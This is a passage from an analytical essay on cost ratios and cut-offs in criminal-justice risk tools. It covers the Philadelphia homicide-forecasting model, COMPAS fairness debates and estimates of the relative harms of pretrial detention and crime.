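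The researchers built the model from 30,000 cases, in which 322 people, or 1.1%, had faced such a charge. They used a random forest, which grows hundreds of decision trees on different random samples of the cases and takes a majority vote. To build in the cost ratio, they adjusted the number of murder cases and other cases in each tree's sample by trial and error. The model made 1,764 false positives and 185 false negatives, or about 9.5 false positives for each false negative, which they described as "very close to the target cost ratio of 10 to 1".

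But 9.5 is the ratio of false alarms to misses. The officials' 10:1 should be compared with the number of false alarms for each murderer the model finds, because that is the trade the department makes when it acts on the flags. The model correctly flagged 137 people, with 12.9 false alarms for each. Officials who think a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should accept no more than ten false alarms for each murderer found. *Forecasting Murder* reports the 12.9 (as a little under 13) but doesn't compare it with the 10.

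The researchers then tried the model on 33,190 cases that they had not used to build it.

| | Charged with homicide or attempt | Not charged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 |

The error-count ratio here is 11.1, again close to the target. But the model raises 14.9 false alarms for each correct flag, so flagging this group makes sense only if a miss is at least 14.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Leaving everyone else unflagged makes sense only if a miss is at most about 155 times as bad (30,652 divided by 198). The model's flags therefore fit any cost ratio from about 15 to 155, which excludes the ratio that officials gave.

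If the department had picked 9.5% of these people at random, it could have expected about 3,120 false alarms and 312 misses, which would also have met the researchers' target of 10 to 1. If the model had caught 100 more of the murderers with no extra false alarms, its forecasts would have been better, but the ratio of false alarms to misses would have risen from 11.1 to 22.4. An analyst trying to keep the ratio near 10 would then have had to raise the cut-off and miss some of those murderers again.

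### Checking Seed's reply

Paul Seed of King's College London pointed out the mistake in a letter, *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009). The *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* printed it in 2010, and *Authors' response*, the Philadelphia researchers' reply, appeared in the same issue. Seed used the $1/(1+R)$ formula from the previous section, which gives a cut-off of 9.1% at 10:1. He added up the harm in the test cases, counting each false alarm as 1 unit and each miss as 10. The model's errors came to $2{,}193 + 10 \times 198 = 4{,}173$ units, while flagging nobody would have produced 3,480.

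The second total, for flagging nobody, should be 3,450, because the table gives 147 + 198 = 345 people charged, not the 348 Seed used. By the department's own ratio, using the model still does about 21% more harm than using no model. The totals at other ratios follow.

| Cost ratio | Flag nobody | Use the model's flags | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 3,450 | 4,173 | 32,845 |
| 15:1 | 5,175 | 5,163 | 32,845 |
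| 50:1 | 17,250 | 12,093 | 32,845 |
| 100:1 | 34,500 | 21,993 | 32,845 |
| 200:1 | 69,000 | 41,793 | 32,845 |

Seed is right that the model breaks even at about 15:1. At 100:1, Seed put the saving at 38%, and the table gives 36%.

The letter contains a more confusing error. Seed wrote that a person whom the model flagged in the training data had a 12% chance of a homicide charge, calculated as 137/1,764. That fraction is 7.8%, and its denominator leaves out the 137 people who were correctly flagged. The correct figure is 137/1,901, or 7.2%. Seed may have confused the percentage with the 12.9 false alarms per correct flag. A 12% chance is above Seed's own cut-off of 9.1%, which would make the flags worth acting on, but 7.2% is below it, in line with Seed's totals. Seed also wrote that for half the flagged people to be murderers, a flag would have to be 46.6 times as likely for a future murderer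 as for anyone else. At this base rate it would have to be 92 times as likely, and the model's flags were 7.2 times as likely.

Seed's totals show that the department set its cut-off too low for a 10:1 ratio, not that the model ranked people badly. A higher cut-off might have identified a smaller group with a risk above 9.1%, and flagging that group would have been better than flagging nobody. Seed did not recommend flagging nobody, and thought 10:1 might be too low.

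Seed also objected to the way *Forecasting Murder* compared methods. The researchers reported that logistic regression, a standard way of estimating probabilities, flagged only two of the 30,000 people. But they had apparently left its cut-off at 50%, which implies a 1:1 cost ratio, while building a ratio of roughly 10:1 into the random forest. So the comparison reflected the difference in cut-offs as much as the difference in methods. Because the logistic regression flagged almost nobody, its errors at 10:1 totalled 3,211 units in the training data, compared with 3,614 for the random forest. A fair test would have applied the 9.1% cut-off to the logistic regression's probabilities.

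These totals may understate the model's performance, because they count a person as a murderer only if prosecutors filed a charge. *Forecasting Murder* notes that fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders appeared to lead to an arrest, so some of the 2,193 false positives may have been correct. Suppose that for every person charged, another committed the same crime without being charged, and that the model flagged both kinds equally often. The flagged group would then contain 294 offenders and 2,046 others, or about 7 false alarms for each correct flag. At 10:1, the model's weighted errors would total 6,006, compared with 6,900 for flagging nobody. That assumption is probably too generous to the model, since people who were not on probation committed many of the unsolved murders, but it shows that the result at 10:1 depends heavily on the quality of the data.

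### What a false positive meant

The verdict depends even more on what happens to people who are wrongly flagged. Seed took a false positive to mean keeping someone in prison unnecessarily. The officials were thinking of extra supervision. *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's 2017 digest of the study, describes the error as placing someone in a unit with more intensive supervision and services than they needed.

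The Philadelphia Adult Probation and Parole Department's *Strategic Anti-Violence Unit (SAV-U)* describes how the unit's five officers supervised at most 15 people each. Every person had at least one office visit a week, a weekly home or field visit with two plainclothes police officers, and drug tests. They also had therapy if a psychiatric social worker saw a need. This supervision is intrusive, but far milder than prison.

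Suppose, for illustration, that needless imprisonment is five times as bad as needless time in this unit. Anyone who accepts 10:1 for prison must then accept 50:1 for the unit, and at 50:1 using the model leads to 30% less harm than flagging nobody. If prison were twenty times as bad, the ratio for the unit would be 200:1, and putting all 33,190 people under intensive supervision would minimize total harm. That would take more than 2,200 officers at 15 people each. The department thought it might need 100 just to cover the people at high risk, so the calculation would have to include staff costs well before the ratio reached 200:1.

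The officials' 10:1 ratio is strangely low for supervision. It implies that eleven needless periods of weekly visits are worse than one killing or attempted killing. The officials said that false alarms did not especially trouble them, so they probably didn't believe this. Their true ratio may well have been within the model's range of 15 to 155, in which case the researchers' mistake gave the department something closer to what it wanted. The department used a different ratio for its later models, which sort people into high, moderate and low risk.

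All these totals assume that flagging a future murderer prevents the murder. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Intensive Supervision*, Hyatt and Barnes (2017) tested closer supervision in Philadelphia on people whom a later random forest had classed as likely to commit a serious offence. They randomly assigned 447 people to intensive supervision and 385 to ordinary probation. After a year, the two groups had offended at the same rate, for violent and other crimes. But the intensively supervised people absconded more often, faced more charges of breaking probation rules, and went to jail at a significantly higher rate. According to CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website on programme evaluations, neither the participants nor their officers knew they were in a trial, so expectations are less likely to have influenced the results.

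The trial doesn't settle whether the anti-violence unit prevented murders. Its 832 people were too few to detect a change in something so rare, and it tested supervision without the unit's police visits. *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime* (Hyatt 2015) concludes only that such supervision is unlikely to reduce crime when used alone. Still, the trial's results raise the estimated harm of a false positive, since closer supervision sent more people to jail, and lower the estimated benefit of a correct flag.

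Both changes raise the break-even point. The fuller cost table counts the burden on everyone flagged, and the department supervised 2,340 people to reach 147 future offenders. If supervision stopped all 147, it would be worthwhile if a homicide or attempt was at least 16 times as bad as a spell of supervision. That ratio would rise to 32 if supervision stopped half of them, and to 159 if it stopped one in ten. If it stopped none, no cost ratio could justify the unit as a way to prevent murder, though the department might still value the therapy and the help with jobs.

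Philadelphia judges had meanwhile asked for the homicide forecasts to help with bail. In a bail decision, a flag could put a person in jail, a harm much closer to the one Seed had assumed. Officials had chosen the 10:1 ratio with weekly visits in mind, so a judge who used the same flags to detain people would need a different ratio and cut-off.

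## When a cut-off does and does not express a judgement

Officials in Philadelphia said missing a future murderer was ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, but the model's flags made sense only if the ratio was between about 15 and 155. Either the stated ratio or the implied range could be taken as the department's judgement. People who say every cut-off encodes a judgement about relative harm are usually making three claims at once, and some can be true of a cut-off while others are false.

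Saying that a cut-off has an implied cost ratio is a claim about arithmetic. Saying that somebody held that ratio, or would endorse it after seeing the calculation, is a psychological claim, and saying that somebody is answerable for it is an ethical one. In Philadelphia, neither figure is enough to determine whether the officials or the researchers should answer for the difference.

The philosopher Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, calls cut-offs value-laden because they reflect how decision-makers weigh false positives against false negatives. That joins the arithmetic claim to the psychological one, and Long is open about the idealisations involved. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

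1. The score is a calibrated probability of the harm that matters.
2. The action prevents that harm.
3. Whoever set the cut-off was free to set it elsewhere.
4. One cost ratio fits everyone the tool scores.
5. The two harms may be traded against each other.

The formula $(1-p^*)/p^*$ gives a misleading number if the score, the action or the uniform ratio is not as the list describes. If nobody was free to choose the cut-off, the number may describe the rule correctly without reflecting anyone's opinion. If the harms must not be traded off against each other, officials can act as though they had a ratio while rejecting the comparison.

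### Arrests standing in for crimes

Courts detain people to prevent crimes, but the tools predict arrests. If police arrest a share $a$ of the people who offend and nobody else, a group with a rearrest rate of $r$ has a true risk of $r/a$. For defendants with the PSA's violence flag, $r$ is about 8% over six months, so detaining them all breaks even at a ratio of 11.5:1. If police catch only half of the offenders, the true risk is 16% and the ratio for violent crime itself is 5.25:1. If police catch every offender, but a quarter of the people they arrest did nothing, the true risk is 6% and the ratio is 15.7:1. The same court rule therefore implies different ratios depending on the facts about policing.

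Those facts vary by crime and by place. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that arrest rates for violent crimes vary so much that a tool trained on arrests could severely underestimate the risk of some groups, such as sex offenders.

Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police often arrest Black and white people who commit the same offence at different rates, particularly for low-level crimes such as minor drug use, so a tool that predicts any arrest can overstate the risk of Black defendants. Developers often respond by predicting only arrests for violent crime. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, give this some support, citing research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violence matched what victims reported. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* found that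 police were generally more likely to arrest white offenders than Black ones for assault and robbery, which would bias predictions in the opposite direction. Its results also varied with the sample of crimes. A court that wants to correct for the bias therefore can't assume its direction.

The gap between any arrest and a violent one is larger still. Mayson cites early results from Kentucky, where defendants in the PSA's high-risk group had a 23% chance of rearrest for anything within six months. Detaining people at that risk makes sense at a ratio of 3.3:1 or more, which a legislator who pictures a robbery might readily accept. Suppose that one in five of those rearrests is for violence. The chance of a violent rearrest is then 4.6%, and justifying detention on that risk alone takes a ratio of at least 20.7:1. The legislator's ratio was for a different harm from the one the tool predicts.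 This kind of confusion is easy to fall into, and according to Long, a 2011 practitioners' guide to COMPAS did not remind its users that reoffending and rearrest are different things.

A score can also be right on average but wrong for a large group. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that women usually pose a lower risk of violence than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. Some places, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women and men. Suppose that 20% of men with a score of 20% offend, but only 12% of women with that score do. A court that detains everyone at 20% then applies a ratio of 4:1 to men and 7.3:1 to women, although nobody decided to treat them differently.

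### What detention prevents

Detention stops nearly all crime outside the jail while it lasts, and researchers often build this into their measures. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025), which uses New York City bail records, defines misconduct as missing court or being arrested for a new crime before trial, so a detained defendant can't commit any "by construction". Such a measure leaves out anything that happens after the case ends.

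Suppose that detention raises the chance of a later offence by $q$, either because jail cost the person a job or a home, or because it only postponed a crime. With $D$ for the harm of a detention and $V$ for the harm of a crime, detaining someone now costs $D + qV$ and releasing them costs $pV$. The cut-off rises from $D/V$ to

$$p^* = \frac{D}{V} + q$$

An observer who sees a 20% cut-off and ignores $q$ will conclude that officials consider the crime five times as bad as the detention. If officials do take later offending into account, the same cut-off means something else:

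| Rise in later offending | What a 20% cut-off says about the crime |
|---|---|
| None | 5 times as bad as the detention |
| 5 points | 6.7 times |
| 10 points | 10 times |
| 15 points | 20 times |
| 20 points | No ratio justifies the cut-off |

For people with the violence flag, an eight-point rise in later violence would cancel the entire benefit of detaining them.

The size of $q$ is hard to establish. Jail could affect a person's future by making conviction more likely. Megan Stevenson studied 331,971 Philadelphia cases that were assigned by chance to eight bail magistrates, some more lenient than others. By comparing the magistrates, Stevenson found that detention made conviction 13% more likely. The PSA gives points for past convictions and past incarceration, so a detained defendant may get a higher score at the next arrest without having behaved any worse. Stevenson's estimate assumes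 that the magistrate affects the verdict only through detention and that strict magistrates detain everyone whom lenient ones would. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) re-examines the study and finds that these assumptions can hold for some types of crime and fail for others.

*Triage Score* reports rearrests within two years for a Utah experiment in which some judges did not have access to the PSA. Among people whom the PSA would have released, police rearrested 9.8% of those these judges released and 14.0% of those on whom they imposed cash bail. Where the PSA advised against simple release, the figures were 17.4% and 23.1%. This is consistent with bail causing crime, but the judges had also read the police account of each arrest and may have set bail for the people who worried them most. On the other hand, anyone who stayed in jail had less time in which to be rearrested,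 which would lower the figures for bail.

Cash bail also complicates the premise, because the judge sets a sum of money and the defendant's savings determine whether it leads to jail. Between 2006 and 2013, 40% of Philadelphia defendants with bail of $500 or less stayed in jail, according to a study that Mayson cites. A cut-off for setting bail is a cut-off for detention only for people who can't pay. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* leaves open whether a judge who sets an unaffordable sum has granted bail or denied it.

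### More than two options

Most courts can also release people under supervision, and this changes what a detention cut-off implies. Suppose officials consider a crime four times as bad as a detention, and supervision a quarter as bad as detention, and supervision halves a person's risk. Supervision then beats release when the risk is above 12.5%, and detention beats supervision only when the risk is above 37.5%. An observer who assumed that the alternative to detention was plain release would wrongly infer from the 37.5% cut-off that the officials consider a crime about 2.7 times as bad as a detention.

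A judge may also care whether a milder order would have worked. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, study cost tables in which the harm of a decision depends partly on what would have happened under the decisions the judge did not take. They prove that with only two options, any such table that researchers can use to compare policies from data ranks the policies in the same order as some ordinary table without that dependence. With three options, this is not generally true.

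In this example, two defendants would each have a 30% risk of committing a crime under supervision. A crime costs 10, supervision costs 1 and detention costs 3, plus another 4 when the detained person would not have committed a crime if released.

| | Risk if released | Cost of release | Cost of supervision | Cost of detention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant A | 90% | 9 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Defendant B | 50% | 5 | 4 | 5 |

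The choice with the lowest expected cost is to detain A and supervise B. An ordinary table could lead to that pair of decisions only in a tie. The expected result of supervision is the same for A as for B, and so is that of detention, so the table must rank the two options the same way for both defendants. The judge's view about needless harshness is coherent, but no cost ratio between false negatives and false positives can express it.

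It can also be hard to measure how well decisions serve some views of this kind. A judge might think it especially bad to release someone who then offends if supervision would have prevented the offence. To give such cases extra weight, a researcher would need to know how the same person would behave with and without supervision, and *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) explains that nobody ever observes both. Koch and Imai show that researchers can compare policies only if the table adds up separate terms for each possible outcome, with no term that depends on two outcomes at once unless it is the same for every decision. This restriction disappears if a harsher order never turns anyone into an offender, but people who think that jail causes some crime reject that assumption. A court that considers it worse to cause a crime by jailing someone than to fail to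 prevent one has a clear judgement but no general way to estimate how well its decisions serve it.

In Utah, the evaluation of the PSA itself depended on such choices. Judges were harsher than the tool. In 52.7% of all cases where they had not seen its advice, they imposed cash bail although it recommended release. The share was 46.1% when they had seen it. *Triage Score* found that judges with the PSA did better over a wider range of assumptions as the assumed cost of bail rose. Once the costs also depended on whether bail had been unnecessary or had prevented something, it was harder to determine which system was better.

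### Capacity and inherited settings

The arithmetic claim still holds when places are limited. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, when risk varies smoothly across defendants, the best rule for a court that must detain a fixed share of them is also the best rule for a court that weighs crimes against detentions at some fixed ratio. Each share corresponds to exactly one ratio. A jail's size, or a limit on caseloads like that of Philadelphia's anti-violence unit, can therefore be converted into a ratio.

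The psychological claim, that officials believe the ratio implied by their cut-off, is weaker. A shortage of jail beds can produce a ratio far from what anyone thinks is right. If a county built its jail decades ago to fit a budget, no one there today has to believe the ratio that the number of beds implies.

The commissioners who vote each year on the jail budget may still be answerable for the cost ratio a cut-off implies. They can find out how risky the last person detained and the first person released were. If they then keep the same number of beds, they have accepted the trade-off, whatever reason they give for the budget. If they never ask, the ratio isn't their opinion, but ignorance is a poor defence when the information is easy to get.

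Officials can have a good reason to keep a cut-off they would not have chosen. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) examines the pretrial scoring rule in Dane County, Wisconsin. The rule always gives people with the same record the same score, so the county has no direct evidence of what would happen if it classified them differently. The paper's method changes the existing rule only when it can limit the probability that the change makes things worse. In the paper's analysis, the county could safely classify some arrestees as lower risk if the cost assigned to a new violent arrest was low enough. At a higher cost, an official who left the rule alone might be unsure of the consequences of changing it. An observer who inferred a cost ratio from the unchanged rule would then mistake the official's caution for a judgement about the relative costs of crime and jail.

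One way to test whether a cut-off expresses a judgement is to tell the people who keep it what it implies and see what they do. Suppose a county board learns that its software's default of 0.5 treats a crime as twice as bad as a detention. If the board votes to keep the default because that ratio sounds right, the cut-off expresses the board's judgement from then on. If the board is shocked and changes it, the default never expressed its judgement, though people may have spent years in jail or at liberty because of it.

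### Different crimes and different people

A single cut-off for "new crime" treats a stolen bicycle and a shooting alike. Corbett-Davies and colleagues state that their basic model assigns the same cost to every violent crime and the same cost to every detention, and that both assumptions can be relaxed. The natural fix is to set the cut-off on expected harm instead of probability. Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of shoplifting, another has a 5% chance of armed robbery, and a robbery is 20 times as bad as a theft. Measured in thefts, the expected harms are 0.3 and 1. If detention does as much harm as half a theft, the county should release the first defendant and detain the second, whereas a 20% cut-off on the chance of any crime does the reverse.

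New Jersey adjusts for severity through the current charge, which can raise a recommendation or override the score. That makes sense as a judgement about future harm only to the extent that the charge predicts what sort of crime the person would commit next. Someone facing a firearm charge, for example, might be most likely to shoplift. If legislators simply consider it intolerable to release people accused of murder, the rule expresses a judgement about the accusation rather than about future harm.

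The harm of detention also varies. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that detaining a parent who is their children's only carer does more harm than detaining someone without dependants. Long sees many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is systematically worse for Black defendants and their communities, which might justify a higher cut-off for them. It is less clear which harms should count. If effects on other people matter, a court could have a reason to detain irritating people more readily because fewer others would miss them.

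### Equal error rates in Broward County

Another reason many people propose different cut-offs for racial groups is to equalise the groups' error rates. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, counting a score of 5 or more out of 10 as high risk. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had been labelled high risk. Among those who were rearrested, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had been labelled low risk. ProPublica called the tool biased. The tool's makers replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups, and indeed, among defendants who scored 7, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants were rearrested.

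Both sides' figures were right. In Broward, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. When rearrest rates differ, a calibrated tool with one cut-off almost always produces unequal false positive rates. An example with two invented groups of 1,000 people shows why.

| Group | 10% risk | 20% risk | 40% risk | Would not offend | Needlessly detained at a 20% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
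| North | 700 | 200 | 100 | 850 | 220 (26%) |
| South | 460 | 200 | 340 | 778 | 364 (47%) |

The county treats people with the same risk alike, but the false positive rate is much higher in South, where more people are above the cut-off. Raising South's cut-off to 40% lowers its false positive rate to 26%. The county then releases 200 South defendants with a 20% risk but still jails 200 North defendants with the same risk. The change results in 160 fewer needless detentions and 40 more offences. North's cut-off is consistent with cost ratios from 4 to 9, and South's with ratios from 1.5 to 4. Unless both ratios are exactly 4, the county treats a needless detention as less serious, relative to a missed offence, when the defendant comes from North than when the defendant comes from South.

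Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule with equal false positive rates uses group-specific cut-offs. They give the example of 20% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants, which would mean ratios of 4:1 and 9:1. They then measured the effect in the records of 3,377 Broward defendants, counting rearrests for a violent crime within two years. Each rule had to detain 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS scored 5 or above. With a single cut-off, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no violent rearrest, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

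Enforcing three different definitions of fairness had these estimated effects, compared with the single cut-off:

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

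An official who equalises the rates need not believe that jail is less harmful to a white defendant. The two ratios result from pursuing equal rates as well as minimising total harm. The arithmetic claim is true here only if one assumes that minimising total harm was the sole aim. People on either side of the cut-offs are still treated differently at the same risk, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that American courts would apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to any rule that did this by race.

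Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In Long's main example, a teacher marks papers from two sections of a course, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. In the first section, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs, 2 of them wrongly, so 10% of the A papers get a B. In the second section, 10 papers deserve an A and 20 a B. The teacher gives 20 Bs, 4 of them wrongly, so 40% of the A papers get a B. A student who wrongly got a B in the second section might complain that this error was four times as likely there, but has no reason to wish to have been in the first section, because the same paper would have been marked the same way. Long concludes that someone with no reason to prefer the other group has no complaint of unfairness between groups.

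Long adds a case in which equalising false positive rates would hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose the county gave money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal rates would then require a higher cut-off for Black defendants, and some of them would lose a payment that equally risky white defendants received.

The best reply is that a defendant's group, unlike a student's section, can affect the score. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a Black defendant may have a longer arrest record than a white defendant who behaved in the same way, and so has a reason to prefer the other group's treatment. Long accepts much of this and agrees that racially biased arrests probably make COMPAS miscalibrated as a measure of crime. Long also accepts that false positives may do more damage where they are concentrated, because jailing a large share of a community's harmless members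 can have compounding effects, and this would be a reason for a higher cut-off there.

These replies show that a gap in false positive rates can be a symptom of something unfair, but they don't support making equal rates the target. Correcting biased records, or counting the damage to a community, would move the cut-offs by an amount that depends on the bias or the damage, and the rates would be equal only by coincidence.

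Calibrated scores and a single cut-off don't guarantee fairness either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20% of people reoffend. The official sorts Black defendants carefully into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but labels every white defendant 20%. The scores are calibrated, and a 30% cut-off for everyone looks neutral, but it detains only Black defendants. Calculating the implied cost ratio would give the same range for both groups and would not reveal the discrimination.

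### Whether the harms may be traded

Some people would reject the calculation even with perfect scores and a free choice of cut-off. Mayson recounts that critics of pretrial detention a generation earlier argued that no probability of future crime was enough to justify it. In 1970 the law professor Laurence Tribe attacked an early proposal as revealing "the inability to predict with even the slightest confidence" which defendants would offend. Tribe's objection weakens as prediction improves.

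A stronger objection doesn't depend on bad predictions. A criminal court jails people for what they did, and the accused can contest the evidence. Someone detained on a score can't prove that they would have stayed out of trouble, and loses their liberty for other people's benefit. On this view, the state wrongs even the people it correctly flagged, since it jails them for something they have not yet done. Long, who otherwise works with expected harm, finds this quite plausible.

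Mayson presents the hardest case for defenders of detention. In this hypothetical, a state runs a risk tool at its Department of Motor Vehicles and sends every visitor with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months, the figure for Florida's high-risk defendants, to short-term detention. Most people would find this outrageous, but it is difficult to say why a defendant with the same score is different. A pending charge may raise someone's risk, but the score can already account for that. Mayson examines constitutional, moral and practical grounds for treating defendants as a special case and finds no clear basis for it.

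This argument shows that the defendant and the driver should be treated alike, which is compatible with detaining both. A prohibition also requires that detaining the driver would be wrong at any risk, and the example doesn't show that. Perhaps 16% is just too low. If the tool gave a visitor a 95% chance of killing someone that week, many people who objected to the original scheme would want the state to step in, so they were applying a high cut-off rather than a prohibition. Even Blackstone, as Mayson notes, accepted far more over-inclusiveness in preventive restraint than in punishment, though he gave no ratio.

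A county's decisions will not usually show whether its refusal to detain reflects an extreme cost ratio or something else, such as a commitment to rights. In the invented county of 1,000 people, nobody's risk is above 50%, so releasing everyone fits any ratio up to 1:1. An official who thinks the two errors are equally bad could release everyone without any commitment to rights. Releasing someone with a 99% risk would require a ratio of 1:99 or lower, but real tools rarely give anyone such a score.

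A different kind of case separates the two. Suppose that jailing one innocent person would calm a city and so spare five other innocent people the same time in jail. Anyone minimising harm should jail that person, however terrible they think needless detention is, because both options involve the same harm and the cost ratio doesn't affect the choice. Someone who believes that the state may not jail an innocent person for the benefit of others will refuse. No cost ratio between crime and detention could produce that refusal. Long cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who objected to treating rights violations as a quantity to minimise and called the practice a "utilitarianism of rights".

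Defenders of detention can answer that victims of crime have rights too. That argument works only if a state is as responsible for the robberies it fails to prevent as it is for jailing people. People who accept this will see a refusal to detain as a choice to let victims be harmed. Others will say that the robber wrongs the victim, while the state itself wrongs the detainee.

Some people hold a middle position, that the right gives way when the stakes are high enough, as with the visitor who is almost certain to kill. They do have a cut-off, but it marks the point at which a prohibition stops applying. The formula would turn that point into a number, but predictions based on that number about what they would do about lesser crimes or the five innocent people would be badly wrong. Long cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson for the point that numbers assigned to such outcomes can be used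 to express the conclusions of a moral theory but can't replace the theory.

Officials who refuse on principle to detain anyone for dangerousness are still answerable for the policy. In the invented county, they would owe an explanation to the victims of 130 offences, some of which detention would have prevented. They could explain the policy fully in terms of what a state may do to a person who has not been convicted, without saying how many needless detentions would be justified to prevent one offence.

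## Measuring the harm of detention against the harm of crime

Officials who accept detaining people to prevent crime still have to decide how bad a month in jail is compared with an assault. The risk cut-off for detention is the harm of a detention divided by the harm of a crime, so doubling the estimated harm of detention doubles the cut-off, and doubling the estimated harm of crime halves it. Some researchers have estimated both harms in dollars. Others have asked people how long in jail would be as bad as being robbed or assaulted.

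### What a full account would include

Besides taking away a person's liberty, jail often does other harm. *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (Yang, 2017) reports that detained defendants are more likely to plead guilty and, for several years after arrest, less likely to have a job or use social safety net programmes. *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release* (Severson, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024), a University of New Mexico study of Bernalillo County, reviews earlier research on these harms. In one of the studies it reviews, detention lowered the chance of having a job by 39% in the six months after the case ended, and average monthly wages by 56%. Some employers had fired people while their cases were open, others would not hire someone who had been in jail, and some defendants went on to prison. Danish defendants in pretrial detention faced a higher risk of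 losing the partner or children they lived with. According to studies collected in *Research roundup* (Nam-Sonenstein, 2024), harm can begin on the first day in jail.

Release also causes harm. Victims lose property, suffer injuries and live with the after-effects, and the public pays for police and courts. Crime can also lower house prices and make neighbours trust each other less, though it is hard to trace such effects to one released defendant. Courts lose time when defendants don't turn up. In Philadelphia, 12% of defendants held for more than three days missed a court date, compared with 18% of those released at the start. The public pays for detention as well, which Rabuy (2017) says costs $13.6 billion a year nationally.

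Later crime can count as a harm of either release or detention. Severson and colleagues cite a finding that release raised the chance of rearrest by 13.4 percentage points before the case ended and lowered it by 15.0 points afterwards. For defendants about whom judges disagree, the two effects almost cancel out.

Convictions are harder to classify. Severson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies in which detention's strongest effect was to make a later sentence of incarceration more likely. Pleading guilty to get out of jail clearly harms an innocent person, but for a guilty person the plea may be the outcome the court was meant to reach. Analysts therefore overstate the harm of detention if they count every extra conviction and understate it if they count none.

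### Prices in dollars

Researchers can estimate the value of liberty from what defendants pay for it. Severson and colleagues cite Abrams and Rohlfs (2011), who used the bail that detained people were willing to post to estimate the value of their lost freedom at about $6,770. But the bail people post depends on their savings as well as their wish to be free. Judged by bail alone, the 40% of Philadelphia defendants who stayed in jail on bail of $500 or less would seem to value their freedom at less than $500.

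Lost earnings are easier to measure, but they have a similar flaw, since they make detention seem less harmful for someone who had no job to lose. Severson and colleagues cite an estimate that detained people lose an average of $30,000 in earnings and social benefits.

To estimate the harm of a crime, researchers often ask households what they would pay each year for a programme that cut that crime by 10%. They multiply the answer by the number of households and divide it by the number of crimes the programme would prevent. The estimates from one such survey were about $23,000 for a burglary, $60,000 for a serious assault and $213,000 for an armed robbery.

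In a partial cost-benefit analysis based on existing evidence, Yang finds that pretrial detention causes large losses to society. Yang argues that courts should not detain on risk alone, because defendants with the same risk can lose very different amounts in jail, and suggests tools that estimate the net benefit of detaining a defendant. Another model, which weighs each defendant's likely crimes against the cost of detaining that person, estimates the gain from better decisions at about $78 billion.

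The best-known estimate per person comes from Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang. According to Pacific Standard's *Our Bail System Costs the Country $15 Billion Per Year*, they put the net benefit of release at between $55,143 and $99,124 per defendant "at the margin", meaning people whom a lenient judge would release and a strict one would detain. Ignoring inflation, if a serious assault costs $60,000, each detention would have to prevent about 0.9 more assaults than the researchers counted to cancel out the lower figure. If an armed robbery costs $213,000, preventing about a quarter of an additional robbery per detention would be enough. The cost assigned to each crime matters a good deal, but releasing these defendants still looks right unless the researchers badly undercounted crime.

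Dobbie and Yang find in *The US Pretrial System* that detained defendants miss court less often, but that this improvement cannot justify the economic harm of detention either. If each detention costs the detainee $30,000 and, as the six-point gap in Philadelphia suggests, a hundred detentions prevent six missed court dates, each prevented absence costs $500,000. This figure is rough because the gap compares people who differed in other ways.

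Albright (2025) warns that findings based on small policy changes or on differences between judges may not hold for reforms that would end money bail for many people. The defendants whom every judge detains may well be more dangerous than the ones judges disagree about.

Severson and colleagues make a narrower comparison, using about 16,500 felony cases in Bernalillo County, New Mexico. They compare only the cost of a day in jail with the cost of a day of supervision, and put no price on liberty or crime. The result depends mostly on how they count the cost of jail. The average was $105.54 per person per day, including guards and buildings that the county pays for however many people are inside. If the jail is not full, releasing one person saves much less, and the researchers put this saving at 20% of the average, or $21.10. Supervision cost $8.17 per day without electronic monitoring. Moving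 one person from jail to supervision therefore saves about $97 a day using the average jail cost, or $13 using the lower figure.

Using the lower figure, they estimated that the county could have saved about $1.4 million over some five years by cutting stays to two days for 4,953 people. These people had been held for at least three days and then completed the pretrial period without a missed court date or a new charge. The county could only have identified them in hindsight. The share of defendants with no such failure was 84.6% at the lowest PSA risk level and 48.6% at the highest. A real early-release policy would also include people who go on to miss court dates or face new charges, and those failures should be counted too.

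National totals are even weaker evidence. Prison Legal News' *Total Cost of Pretrial Detention Estimated at up to $140 Billion Annually* describes a report whose figure is based on the assumption that every dollar spent on jail causes up to ten dollars of other costs, so halving that ratio would halve the total.

### Jail time as the unit of harm

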